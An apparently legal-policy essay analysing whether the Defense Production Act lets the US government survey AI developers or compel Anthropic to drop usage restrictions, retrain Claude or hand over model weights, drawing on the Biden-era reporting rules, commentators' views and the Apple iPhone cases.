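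The reporting requirement did not set a standard that models had to meet, or give Commerce the power to stop a training run or block a release. A company could have reported terrible test results and published its model the next day. If the government learned of a dangerous model this way, it would have needed another law to act. Mace's description of the requirement as "gatekeeping" is therefore inaccurate.

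#### Repeated reports and compulsory tests

Chilson objected in particular to the word "ongoing," arguing that the Act does not let the president "micromanage industries" indefinitely. The government can fairly answer that Congress let the president require reports and "the keeping of such records," duties that naturally continue over time. AI companies were also changing their models so quickly that a single survey would soon be out of date.

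A bigger problem for the quarterly rule is that an official must define the scope and purpose of an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" in advance. This requirement fits a study with a clear subject better than permanent supervision. Under the proposal, the bureau's questions would cover the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them, and one of those topics was any other information about safety and reliability. The bureau could have met this objection by fixing its questions and setting a date to review whether it still needed the answers.

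It is also unclear whether the government could make companies run tests. The attorneys general read the order as requiring companies to "conduct various tests based on federal regulations." But the temporary requirement covered only tests a company had already conducted. The permanent one was ambiguous. It required companies to report the results of tests based on federal guidance, which could mean that they had to run those tests or only that they had to report the results if they did. A power to "obtain" information is a doubtful basis for the stricter reading, because a company that has not run a test has no results to hand over.

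#### A narrower version

Ashley Mehra, a law student writing for the free-market Mercatus Center shortly before Trump revoked Biden's order, agreed that section 4555 is broad. But *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) argues that the words "enforcement or administration" tie every demand to the Act's main purpose, ensuring that critical goods and services are available for national defense. The order also addressed fraud, discrimination, bias and lost jobs, and she thought its connection to defense was too loose.

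This criticism is stronger against the order as a whole than against its reporting section. Most of the 2023 order rested on other powers and directed federal agencies' work. The reports under section 4.2 covered training, security and tests for dangerous abilities, not discrimination or jobs.

Mehra thought a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries might exploit. The order would need a clear connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat and a concrete defense need. This is a large concession to the Biden administration, because the information Commerce wanted included security weaknesses. She also suggested requiring developers to train their models to counter attacks by adversaries. Section 4555 could not support that requirement, because it lets the government collect information but not order changes to a product.

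Democrats mostly defended the order on policy grounds. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the March 2024 hearing, said it balanced innovation with equity. The Washington Times (2024) reported that others praised Biden for acting while Congress had failed to write rules. Congress's slowness does not give a president legal authority, though it may be a good reason to want an order.

Mace raised a practical objection, citing a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government's list of large computing clusters would become a target list for foreign spies and hackers. The confidentiality rule punishes officials who leak the information but doesn't protect Commerce's computers from hackers. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

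The January 2024 survey was probably lawful where it asked about training plans, security and reliability. The quarterly rule was more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially in its open-ended questions about misuse. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on either.

### Title I and Title VII compared

Rozenshtein points out the irony of Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, since Republicans had called even Biden's reporting requirements overreach.

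The maximum criminal penalty is the same under Title I and Title VII, so it is a poor guide to how heavily each can burden a company. A developer that answers a Title VII survey has to reveal secrets, but it keeps its customers, contract terms and model. A Title I order can require the developer to serve the government before other customers, and the government might also try to use one to change the contract terms or the model.

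| | Title I: priorities and allocations | Title VII: information-gathering power |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can compel | Priority for defense orders, acceptance of those orders, and the allocation of materials, services and facilities | Information, reports, record-keeping, inspections and sworn testimony |
| From whom | For compelled acceptance, any person the president finds capable of the work; for allocation, those who control the resources | Any person, with or without a government contract |
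| On what finding | That the action is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense; controlling a material's general civilian distribution also requires findings of scarcity and hardship | That the information is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, which includes industrial-base studies; officials must define the inquiry and confirm that adequate data do not already exist |
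| Effect on the firm's business | Can delay other customers' orders, commit capacity to the government and redirect supply | Costs staff time and exposes secrets to the government, but leaves products, customers and contract terms unchanged |
| Maximum criminal penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for a willful violation | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for a willful violation |

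## Does the Biden-era use settle that the Act covers AI?

The shortest argument that the Defense Production Act covers AI is that the government has already used it on AI companies. In steps, it runs:

1. The Biden administration used the Act on AI developers.
2. That use shows that the Act covers their industry.
3. Any industry that Title VII covers, Title I covers too.
4. So Title I covers AI developers.

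This argument would let the government avoid the question of whether a model is a material or a service. But its third step is wrong as a general statement about the Act, and its second step proves less than it seems to.

### What the government did

The first step is true, and the Commerce Department still counted its survey of AI developers as part of its normal work after Trump took office. In 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, the department asked the White House budget office to renew its permission to survey industries. That request, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, cites section 705 and lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among recent surveys, next to studies of flu vaccines and older kinds of computer chips. The AI assessment is presumably the January 2024 survey.

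A 1994 study of the AI industry, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Assessments*, does not appear to be a second precedent, because Commerce named two defense authorization acts as the authority for it, not the Defense Production Act. Commerce sent companies and universities a questionnaire for the study. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, as the study was titled, describes a world market of about $900 million, in which only one specialist vendor had sales of more than $40 million.

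The phrase "critical technology" in the 1994 study's title also does little to help the government. Commerce used the term as those other laws did, whereas under the Defense Production Act its meaning now depends on a designation by the president. Nobody disputes that officials have thought AI important to the military for more than thirty years, as the study shows.

### Whether one use settles what the law means

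Biden's order is a precedent only in the sense that a president has done something similar before. No court reviewed the order, which lasted less than 15 months. The first survey went out almost three months in, and Commerce never finalized the quarterly reporting rule.

The companies' cooperation is weak evidence that the Act covers AI, because they had little reason to sue. Bullock and colleagues noted in July 2024 that nobody had sued, although Republican officials and industry lobbyists had raised the possibility. Many of the leading developers had already agreed to disclose some safety information voluntarily, as Morrison Foerster pointed out soon after Biden signed the order. At the March 2024 hearing, Gerald Connolly named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that had made voluntary commitments on safety and transparency, according to the House Oversight Committee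 transcript. Companies that had made such commitments probably would not risk criminal penalties, or pay for a lawsuit, to avoid a questionnaire.

Companies also made no legal concession by answering the survey. Only Congress can give the president this kind of power over private companies, and a company can't expand that power by answering. If Anthropic answered the survey, it could still argue in a later case that Title I does not allow a particular order.

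#### Executive practice after Loper Bright

Courts can still give weight to the executive branch's reading of a law, but less than they once did. For forty years, under a rule called Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and they may not defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

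Courts may still treat the executive's reading with respect. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that courts had thought such respect especially warranted when the executive adopted its reading around the time Congress passed the law and kept to it. One reason they gave was that the officials concerned were "usually able men" who knew their subject.

Biden's use of the Act on AI companies came too late to be evidence of what its drafters had in mind. He signed his order 73 years after Congress passed the Act, 20 years after Congress added industry studies to section 4555, and 14 years after it widened the definition of services.

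The record on consistency is mixed. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans." Bullock and colleagues quote him to show how unusual Biden's order was. But Commerce kept surveying industries, and in 2003 Congress amended the section to include such studies. This long practice supports the government's claim that it may survey an industry, and a court would probably give the practice some respect. It offers much less support for the claim that the government may require reports indefinitely, because past surveys, as Bullock and colleagues observe, described an industry at a single time.

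Neither claim is about Title I. Even if a court gave the Biden administration's reading full weight, that reading would apply to section 4555, while the Pentagon's threat depended on section 4511.

The government would have a stronger argument if it cited its practice under Title I itself, because agencies have placed rated orders for computing equipment and IT services. But Commerce's rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for a service it does not perform. A judge looking for a consistent executive reading of Title I would find one that favors the Pentagon when it orders existing services, but the developer when the order requires new ones.

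*Loper Bright* also doesn't remove the president's discretion to judge what is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. But judges decide for themselves what "material" means, including whether it covers model weights.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the ruling governs how courts interpret statutes and does not bind the executive branch. A president could therefore still act on a broad reading of the Act until a court stopped him. Barczewski expects that agencies may respond to the ruling by justifying their readings more as a court would. To defend an order to an AI developer, the government would then argue from the Act's definitions and use Biden's survey as a supporting detail at most.

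### A power to ask and a power to order

Section 4555 applies to "any person," while Title I applies to contracts and orders, and to materials, services and facilities. In some cases, therefore, the government may ask for information under Section 4555 but may not issue an order under Title I.

Under section 4555, the government could subpoena an engineer at Anthropic to testify about how the company trains Claude, if the testimony served a proper purpose under the Act. It could not use the priority power to make her take or keep a job, because Congress excluded employment contracts. The president also can't allocate a farm as a facility, because the Act's definition of facilities leaves out farms, but a farmer is still a person from whom the government can demand records.

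Commerce's surveys show the same difference on a larger scale. In its 2025 request, the bureau estimated that it would survey about 28,000 companies a year, at an average of 11 hours each. Its past assessments cover footwear, parachutes, ball bearings, welding and devices for people with disabilities. In 2013 it studied the consumers of American satellite imagery, who were of interest as buyers. In 2004 it studied industry's attitudes toward doing research with the Defense Department, which are a useful subject for a survey but not something the government can allocate.

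The executive branch has separate rules for the two powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page for companies that receive a survey cites section 705 and 15 C.F.R. Part 702, while the rules on rated orders are in Part 700. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a law firm's post on the blog Inside Government Contracts, describes Commerce's September 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports from AI developers. Commerce proposed to do this by amending its survey regulations and left the priority rules unchanged.

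Commerce defended its demands on AI companies as a study of the industrial base. The more convincing that defense is, the less the demands help the government argue that the Act lets it compel companies to supply anything. If the critics were right that Commerce was really regulating AI, the demands were a bolder use of the Act, but a court might well have struck them down.

#### A better version of the argument

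The government could drop the claim that Title I covers whatever Title VII covers and argue from the purpose of section 4555 instead. That section allows only demands for information that help the president administer the Act or study the industrial base. If the rest of the Act gave him no power over anything AI companies do, he would seem to have little need for their answers. By surveying them, the Biden administration assumed that some other part of the Act applied to AI.

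That is a fair inference, but the other part need not be Title I. Commerce said in 2024 that it wanted to know whether the government should stimulate more AI development, and the Act's tool for that is Title III. As Bullock and colleagues explain, the president can use Title III to subsidize a resource or technology after determining, among other things, that it is essential to the national defense. Section 4511(a), the allocation provision in Title I, does not list technologies among what he may allocate. So the government could need information about AI for a subsidy program even if it had no power to allocate AI models.

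The Act's definition of the "domestic industrial base" strengthens the argument because it covers sources of materials or services for national defense. When Commerce studied AI developers as part of that base, it implied that they supply one or the other. Title I's allocation power covers both, along with facilities, so this is the closest the Biden-era use comes to Title I.

The conclusion that AI developers belong to the industrial base is about companies, but an order under Title I has to be for something specific. Anthropic can belong to the industrial base because it sells access to Claude, which is a service. It does not follow that the weights of a commercial model it has never handed to a customer are a material, any more than an airline's place in the industrial base makes its maintenance records a service. Commerce would have had good reason to survey Anthropic whether or not the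 weights are a material.

### What Congress did afterward

Defenders of a broad reading can also argue that Congress accepted it by extending the Act after Biden's order without excluding AI. Courts often presume that when Congress reenacts a statute unchanged, it knows and accepts how others have interpreted it. Members of Congress certainly knew about the order. Before the extension, a House subcommittee held a hearing on it, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged lawmakers to reconsider the Act because of such uses.

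The sequence of events badly weakens this argument. The last long reauthorization came before Biden's order and ran until September 2025. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, more than eight months before Congress next had to extend the Act, so there was no reporting requirement in force for Congress to approve. Congress may just as easily have seen no need to act because the practice had ended.

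Congress also extended the Act only through short stopgaps. Legislators usually vote for a stopgap to keep a law from lapsing while they continue to argue over harder questions, so it would be odd to treat that vote as deciding one of them. And the presumption is strongest when an interpretation is settled. Biden's interpretation had never come before a court, and 20 state attorneys general had called it unlawful.

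Congress can remove doubt about whether the Act covers a practice by amending the Act to include it, as it did for industry studies in 2003, but it has passed no similar amendment on AI.

An extension passed after February 2026 would be no better evidence that Congress accepted Hegseth's reading of Title I, because a member could want the Act for ships and hurricane relief, vote to extend it, and still think the threat against Anthropic was illegal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies," and warned that using it this way would break the bipartisan support for a strong law. Both senators were in the minority, so their objections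 don't show what Congress as a whole thought.

None of this helps Anthropic much either. When Congress extended the Act, it kept general words like "services," which can cover things that did not exist when Congress chose them. The extensions give courts no guidance on how those words apply to AI.

### How much weight lawyers give the precedent

Rozenshtein writes, "The DPA already applies to AI," citing Biden's order as evidence. But he says the precedent "cuts both ways for Anthropic" because the company can less easily argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but not every demand is therefore lawful. He thinks the possible demands under Title I vary enormously and that each needs its own legal analysis.

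The Biden-era use settles the question for the Act as a whole, but less clearly for Title I, because Biden's order shows only that officials thought Title VII reached AI companies. Rozenshtein notes the difference between the titles, so he isn't claiming that the use of one proves the other applies. Anthropic would lose little by dropping the argument that the Act doesn't cover it at all. It could admit that it sells services to the government and still contest what the Pentagon may require of it.

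Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is fairly sympathetic to Biden's order. He and his colleagues called the main public objections to it "legally dubious," though they also thought the order aggressive by historical standards. But they based their analysis of Title I on the Act's text, particularly its broad definition of national defense, rather than on the order. Rozenshtein reports that in February 2026 Bullock said neither side had "a slam dunk" on whether the Pentagon could demand Claude without its contractual restrictions, so he evidently did not think the earlier use had settled the matter.

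Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, gives the precedent even less weight. He told the Associated Press that forcing Anthropic to adapt its model or change its contract terms would be "without precedent" (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The same article lists Biden's order among past uses of the Act, which is consistent with Dodge's claim because demanding test results is different from dictating a company's terms of service. However, a lack of precedent does not by itself make an order unlawful.

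The harshest critics of Biden's order think it was illegal and so proves nothing about whether the Act covers AI. Adam Thierer told the House subcommittee that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law meant to encourage production into a means of restricting it. A court that agreed would give the precedent no weight. But this objection would do little to help Anthropic in a dispute over Title I, because the Pentagon was trying to obtain a supply of Claude, which is much closer to the Act's original purpose than a safety report is.

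The case for coverage does not depend on Biden's order. Baker wrote in 2021, more than two years before it, that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial." Without the order, running Claude for a defense program would still be a service, a data center would still be a facility, and the status of the weights would be as uncertain as it is now. And if Congress had expressly excluded software from the Act's definitions of materials and services, no number of surveys of AI companies would let the president allocate a model.

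The precedent is most useful against the broad objection that a law written for steel mills has nothing to do with software companies. Courts grow suspicious when the executive claims a large new power under an old statute, and the government could cite the 2024 survey to show that the Act had already been used with AI. Anthropic could answer that Commerce has surveyed industries for decades and that nobody had used the Act to rewrite an AI developer's contract.

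## Two demands: dropping usage restrictions and retraining the model

The Pentagon would have had to defend a particular demand on Anthropic, whatever Biden's order shows about the Act as a whole. For any such demand, Rozenshtein suggests asking whether Title I can make a company supply a product it does not currently make or can only redirect existing products, and whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

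This test of whether a product is existing or new is useful because the government's case weakens as a demand moves away from what the company already sells. But neither the Act nor the Commerce Department's rules define "product," so each side can describe the same demand in the way that suits it.

### Priority access to the same model

In the easiest case, the Pentagon orders access to Claude on terms it and Anthropic have already agreed to, and Anthropic serves it before other customers. The model already exists, and other customers are competing for the same computing capacity. Congress described this situation when it let defense orders "take priority" over other contracts.

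A developer would have little reason to fight such an order. It gets paid, it keeps its usage restrictions, and the Act protects it from claims by customers whose work it has to delay. It might argue about the quantity or the delivery date, but the rules have procedures for both. The order could be valuable in a crisis, when military analysts need far more computing capacity than they had contracted for.

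Priority over other customers would have done almost nothing for Hegseth in February 2026, because the Pentagon was already running Claude on classified systems. The Pentagon lacked permission to use the model in two particular ways, which priority would not have given it.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The milder version of Hegseth's threat was to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude but accept "all lawful uses." A defense official told The Washington Post that the Act would compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not." The newsletter post *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026) took this to mean that the Pentagon wanted only to change the contract.

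The government would argue that Claude without the usage restrictions is the same product on different terms. Its weights are the same whether or not the contract bans autonomous weapons. Anthropic's engineers would not have to build anything, and they would have nothing to switch off because the company has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

#### Two routes for the government

One route is the priority power, under which the Pentagon would send Anthropic a rated order for Claude with terms that permit all lawful uses. If the company refused because of its usual terms, the Commerce Department would direct it to accept the order anyway.

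The weakness of this route is that Congress let the president require acceptance to secure priority, but gave him no express power over the other terms. The government's best answer is that a contract consists of its terms. If a supplier could insist on any terms it liked, it could "accept" every rated order at a ruinous price, or on the condition that the buyer never use the goods, which would make the power to require acceptance useless.

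That argument is good against terms a supplier invents to avoid an order, but much weaker against terms the supplier already had. The Commerce Department's rules refer to "regularly established terms," which stops either side from changing the terms for a particular order. If the government demanded that a developer drop its existing usage restrictions, it would be asking a court to let the buyer make such a change even though the supplier may not.

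The other route is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Read literally, this wording would let him allocate Claude's services to the Pentagon on the condition that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Rozenshtein thinks its breadth "arguably tilts in the government's direction."

The government's advantage may be smaller than he suggests. In the Supreme Court's 1944 fuel oil case, the government imposed conditions on a dealer who wanted a share of a scarce supply and whose violations had disrupted the distribution of that supply. In Anthropic's case, the government would allocate a service to itself and impose conditions on the supplier for its own benefit as a customer. Nothing in the text forbids this, but it looks more like a buyer improving its contract than an official distributing supplies.

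#### What Bullock and others concluded

In a statement that thezvi reproduced, Charlie Bullock wrote that Anthropic could arguably reject the order under either of two exceptions in Commerce's rules, because the order asked for a service the company does not perform or because the Pentagon would not meet the company's regular terms. But he did not consider this argument "a slam dunk." He also thought it "far from clear" that the allocation power would authorize the order.

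Bullock and Rozenshtein agree that neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause helps the government, while Bullock thinks it explains why presidents have avoided using the power, since using something so broad in peacetime would look like overreach. A judge who considers only the text will find Rozenshtein's view more persuasive, but one who is suspicious of a power that has hardly been used since the Korean War will side with Bullock.

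Joel Dodge, the Vanderbilt lawyer, was more confident that the government would lose. He told Grantham-Philips that the demand seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law." Neil Chilson, who had attacked Biden's reporting requirement, also opposed Hegseth's plan, but according to thezvi, Chilson thought it was technically legal and wanted Congress to change the law.

#### Whether Anthropic sells an unrestricted version

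Anthropic would probably answer that its restrictions are part of the service. Nobody can buy Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, so the Pentagon is demanding a product that Anthropic does not offer.

Anthropic could compare its ban on use in autonomous weapons to the load limit on a crane. The crane is safe up to a certain weight, and a customer who wants to lift more needs a different one. Amodei described the refusal as a matter of product safety, writing that Anthropic would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk," as quoted in ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*. The government could reply that buyers often exceed a manufacturer's limits at their own risk.

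The comparison does not work for surveillance, where Anthropic's concern was that Claude would do the job well and that existing law did not adequately address the result. That may be a good reason to refuse, but it is about how customers behave and has little to do with what the product can safely do.

Anthropic's own dealings also weaken the claim that its restrictions define the product. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) points out that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Gov for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian version. It then gave up most of the remaining restrictions in its negotiations with the Pentagon. The government would ask why removing the last two would create a new product when removing the others had not.

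Anthropic therefore needs a narrower answer. It cannot say that Claude always comes with a fixed set of restrictions, only that no customer has ever had Claude for these two uses. Anthropic's contracts are not public, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*, but the government could test that claim in a lawsuit by asking for copies.

If the copies showed that Anthropic had sold Claude to a police force under a contract that did not ban mass surveillance, the company could no longer claim that supplying Claude without that ban is a service it does not perform. It would also have trouble calling the ban a regularly established term, and refusing the Pentagon would look like giving a rated customer worse terms than an ordinary one. It would still have its argument about autonomous weapons, because the police contract did not permit them.

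If Anthropic had instead let a bank use Claude for automated lending that its standard policy forbids, that looser contract would barely matter, because the Pentagon was not asking to make loans. An exception matters when it gives another customer permission for the same use the Pentagon wanted. A single short trial would fall somewhere in between, since one exception does not necessarily mean that a term is no longer "regular."

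Other developers' contracts matter less, because the rules refer to the supplier's own terms. Those contracts also differ from one another. Hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon agreement that he said included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But before that deal, Rozenshtein noted that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had done so for classified work.

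Lee and colleagues write that OpenAI protected the limits in its agreement by building safeguards into the technical system and arranging for its own staff to work alongside the government's, whereas Anthropic had relied on contractual bans. The government can say that it is asking for the same product when a limit is only a clause in a contract, but removing a limit built into the software requires changing the software. The existing-or-new-product test therefore gives developers a reason to move their limits from the contract into the model.

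It also means the Pentagon might have gained little by getting the usage restrictions dropped. A new contract would not have changed Claude's training, and a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them regardless of what its developer signs. To change that, the Pentagon would have had to make the much larger demand that Anthropic retrain the model.

### Retraining the model

The senior official who spoke to Axios wanted Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* also reported that the government might use the Act to make the company train a model for the military.

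Developers shape a model's behavior through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Lee and colleagues argue that removing this training would produce "a fundamentally different system" whose behavior in high-stakes settings is unpredictable.

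That is probably too strong as a description of the engineering when the changes are small. A developer can often stop a model from refusing a type of request with fairly little extra training, and most of its other abilities stay the same. But even a small change produces new weights and requires new tests. The Pentagon itself tests every replacement for Claude Gov before approving it. A retrained model therefore looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does.

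The government could reply by pointing to Claude Gov, which Anthropic has already fine-tuned for national security customers. The Pentagon could say that adapting Claude for military use is a service Anthropic already performs, and that it is ordering more of that service. Military buyers constantly order variations on standard goods, such as trucks with armor, and a truck supplier can't always call the armored version a new product.

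Whether this works depends on how generally a court describes the service. Anthropic adapts models for national security work, but it has never trained one to help with lethal strikes that no human has approved. The narrower description better matches what the company has agreed to sell, because Anthropic has always decided for itself how far to adapt its models. Still, the existence of Claude Gov makes the dispute closer than it would be for a developer that sells one model to everybody.

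A developer might also have an internal version without the safety training, as some do to test what a model can do. The government could then demand that version instead of ordering retraining, and the developer would have to rely on the rule that protects items it makes only for its own use.

#### Products a firm does not ordinarily make

If the retrained model is a new product, the government has to show that Title I can make a company supply one. Executive agencies seem to read the Act more broadly than it is written. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security, judging by their websites, seem to take the broad view that companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. He thinks the wording of Obama's 2012 order suggests the same.

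Baker thinks a lawyer can read section 4511(a) either way. He objects that if Congress meant to impose such a burden, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." He leaves policymakers to decide whether such a power would be a good idea, and warns that it would strengthen the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's fears of government commandeering and nationalization.

The government's use of the Act during the pandemic gives the broad view limited support. According to Bullock and colleagues, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services used the priority power to require companies to produce masks and ventilators on the government's timeline. But General Motors, Ford and Merck were willing to help and got the know-how they lacked from a partner, whereas Anthropic knows how to retrain Claude and does not want to.

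Baker's discussion of liability offers another reason to doubt the broad view. Baker thinks the Act's protection from lawsuits does not cover tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries rather than broken contracts, so a developer could be liable for injuries caused by a product it was forced to make. Courts would expect Congress to state expressly that it was displacing state injury law.

Congress has given that kind of protection in a separate law, the PREP Act, which shields the makers of emergency medical products in a pandemic. Even then, Baker writes, some companies seem to have held back during COVID-19 until Congress made clear that the law covered respirators. If Congress had expected the Defense Production Act to push unwilling companies into unfamiliar products, it would probably have dealt with who pays when those products hurt people. Liability would be a real concern for Anthropic,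 which had already warned in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The broad view is therefore plausible for a close variation on something a company sells, but much less plausible for a product the company has deliberately avoided making.

#### "Development" as a service

The government could try to avoid this problem by calling retraining a form of "development," and therefore a service that the president may allocate.

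A sensible version of this argument concerns Anthropic's training capacity. The company has a limited number of engineers and chips for training, and it divides them among several projects. A president could order it to spend a tenth of that capacity on national defense for six months. That would be allocation in the ordinary sense, because time spent on one project is not available for another.

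An order like that would give the Pentagon the engineers' time, but not obviously the right to decide what they design. To get a model without safeguards, the government would have to attach its design requirements as conditions, and its authority to do so would again depend almost entirely on the phrase "upon such conditions."

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a critic of the threat, describes the allocation power more broadly, as letting the government tell a factory how much of a product to make. He believed the Pentagon meant to use this power on Anthropic. But telling a factory to fill an order is closer to compelled acceptance, which the other clause covers.

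Ball is more persuasive about what forced retraining would involve. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he predicted that Pentagon personnel would work inside Anthropic and take part in technical decisions about training and safeguards, an arrangement he called "quasi-nationalization." An official could try to avoid that by specifying, for example, that the model must refuse fewer than one in a thousand requests on a certain test. An unwilling developer could meet that requirement and still deliver a poor model. The government would then have to choose between accepting the model and supervising the retraining, and the Act gives it no clear authority to run a company's research.

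### The Apple cases

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI and federal prosecutors tried to use a law other than the Defense Production Act to make Apple help them get into locked iPhones. Rozenshtein calls these court cases the closest analogy to forced retraining.

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work, as long as the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." In the two best-known cases, the government already had a warrant to search a phone and wanted Apple's help with the search.

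In California, the phone belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting and would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to remove the erase function and the limit on guesses, and indicated that Apple might have to write custom software to do it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. She ruled the day the government applied, before Apple could argue against the order.

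In New York, the phone belonged to Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case. It ran an older operating system that Apple already knew how to get past, and Apple had helped with such phones at least 70 times. But when Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked for its views, Apple opposed the government's request for help. Orenstein (2016) denied the request on February 29 in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*.

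In the New York case, the government asked for help that Apple had given dozens of times. It did not ask Apple to write new software, though people often cite the ruling as a refusal to order that. The California judge did face a demand for new software, and granted it. Orenstein mentioned the California order only to show that the government's theory would let a court make Apple "create a brand new product that impairs the utility" of what it sells. The government later got into both phones by other means and dropped the cases, so no appeals court settled the question.

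#### Why the New York court refused

Orenstein's main reason was that he thought the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." A 1994 wiretapping law requires telephone companies to help investigators but exempts "information services," a category that in his view covered Apple. Congress had spent years considering whether to require more and had not done so.

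Orenstein also weighed three factors from a 1977 Supreme Court case, in which the government had asked the New York Telephone Company to help install a device that records dialed numbers. The factors were how close the company was to the crime, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government needed the help. The telephone company used such devices in its own business and could install one with little effort. Apple, by contrast, marketed its phones' security to customers, did not normally bypass it, and objected to doing so. Orenstein counted those objections as part of the burden, even though unlocking one phone would cost Apple very little.

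At the hearing, Orenstein asked whether the government's theory would let a court force a drug company to supply lethal injection drugs despite its conscientious objection to the death penalty. The government had no ready answer, and later wrote only that it would depend on the facts. He took this as a sign that the government's theory had no limit.

#### How far the analogy holds

The main reason for the New York ruling is much weaker under Title I. The All Writs Act fills gaps in other laws and sets no policy of its own on what companies must do. In the Defense Production Act, Congress expressly gave the president a power to compel. A court therefore could not start by assuming that Congress granted no such power, though it could still ask whether Congress granted the particular power being claimed.

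The three factors do not transfer well either. Section 4511(a) contains no test of how burdensome an order is or whether the company finds it offensive. The president also does not have to prove strict necessity, because he may act when he thinks an order is "appropriate." Orenstein counted against the government its statement to another court that it could unlock some iPhones by itself. Under the Act, the Pentagon's deals with other AI suppliers would not by themselves defeat an order.

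Anthropic is in a weaker position than Apple on closeness. Apple had sold a phone to a stranger who later used it in a crime, while Anthropic had chosen to supply the military, had adapted a model for it and was being paid for the work.

Orenstein's question about limits is still a good one. If "capable" covers anything a company has the skill to make, a president could order much more than AI models. thezvi asks what would stop a president from ordering American car makers to switch to electric vehicles. The government has a better answer here than it had in New York, because Title I requires someone to place an order and pay for it, and the order must promote the national defense. The Pentagon can buy 10,000 electric trucks, but that contract does not let it decide what the public drives. These requirements limit how much the government can demand, but not how unfamiliar or objectionable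 the product can be.

Rozenshtein expects that courts may resist forcing a company to build something "fundamentally at odds with its own product," even under an express statute. That prediction seems right, but a magistrate's refusal under a different law, in a case that involved no new software, is weak legal authority.

### Handing over the weights

The Pentagon could also demand a copy of the model weights. Testing whether the product is existing or new gives an odd result here, because the weights exist but Anthropic may never have sold them. For a company that sells access to a model, the relevant product is what it supplies to customers, not what it has on its servers.

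A government order for another copy of Claude Gov on the same terms would therefore be close to an ordinary priority order. But if the government demanded the weights of a commercial model that has never left Anthropic's control, it would be ordering something the company does not supply.

An official who wanted a model without safeguards might still prefer obtaining the weights to forcing the developer to retrain the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the military needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in the military's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights. With the weights, the Pentagon could have its own engineers or another contractor retrain the model instead of depending on Anthropic's unwilling staff.

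The government would also have to demand a license to alter the file, however, because possessing a copy does not give a customer the legal right to do so. That demand again raises the question of whether the government can dictate terms.

A developer would also argue that an order for its weights is the lapsed power of requisition under another name. That argument goes too far if it means that the government can never force a sale, since every compelled order for goods forces one. It is stronger when the company does not sell the item at all. The order would also be impossible to undo. A developer that gives up computing capacity for a month gets it back afterward, but it cannot be sure of getting back every copy of its weights. There is no obvious fair price, either, for a file that holds most of the company's value.

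### Delaying or withholding a release

The government might one day want to stop a developer from releasing a model it considers too dangerous. The test hardly applies in that case, since the government would not be asking for any product, old or new.

Bullock and colleagues describe an indirect method, in which the government could order companies that do not meet its safety requirements to prioritize work other than developing dangerous models. They consider this possible in theory but unprecedented. They point out that even during the pandemic, the government used the priority power to stimulate production, not to prevent it.

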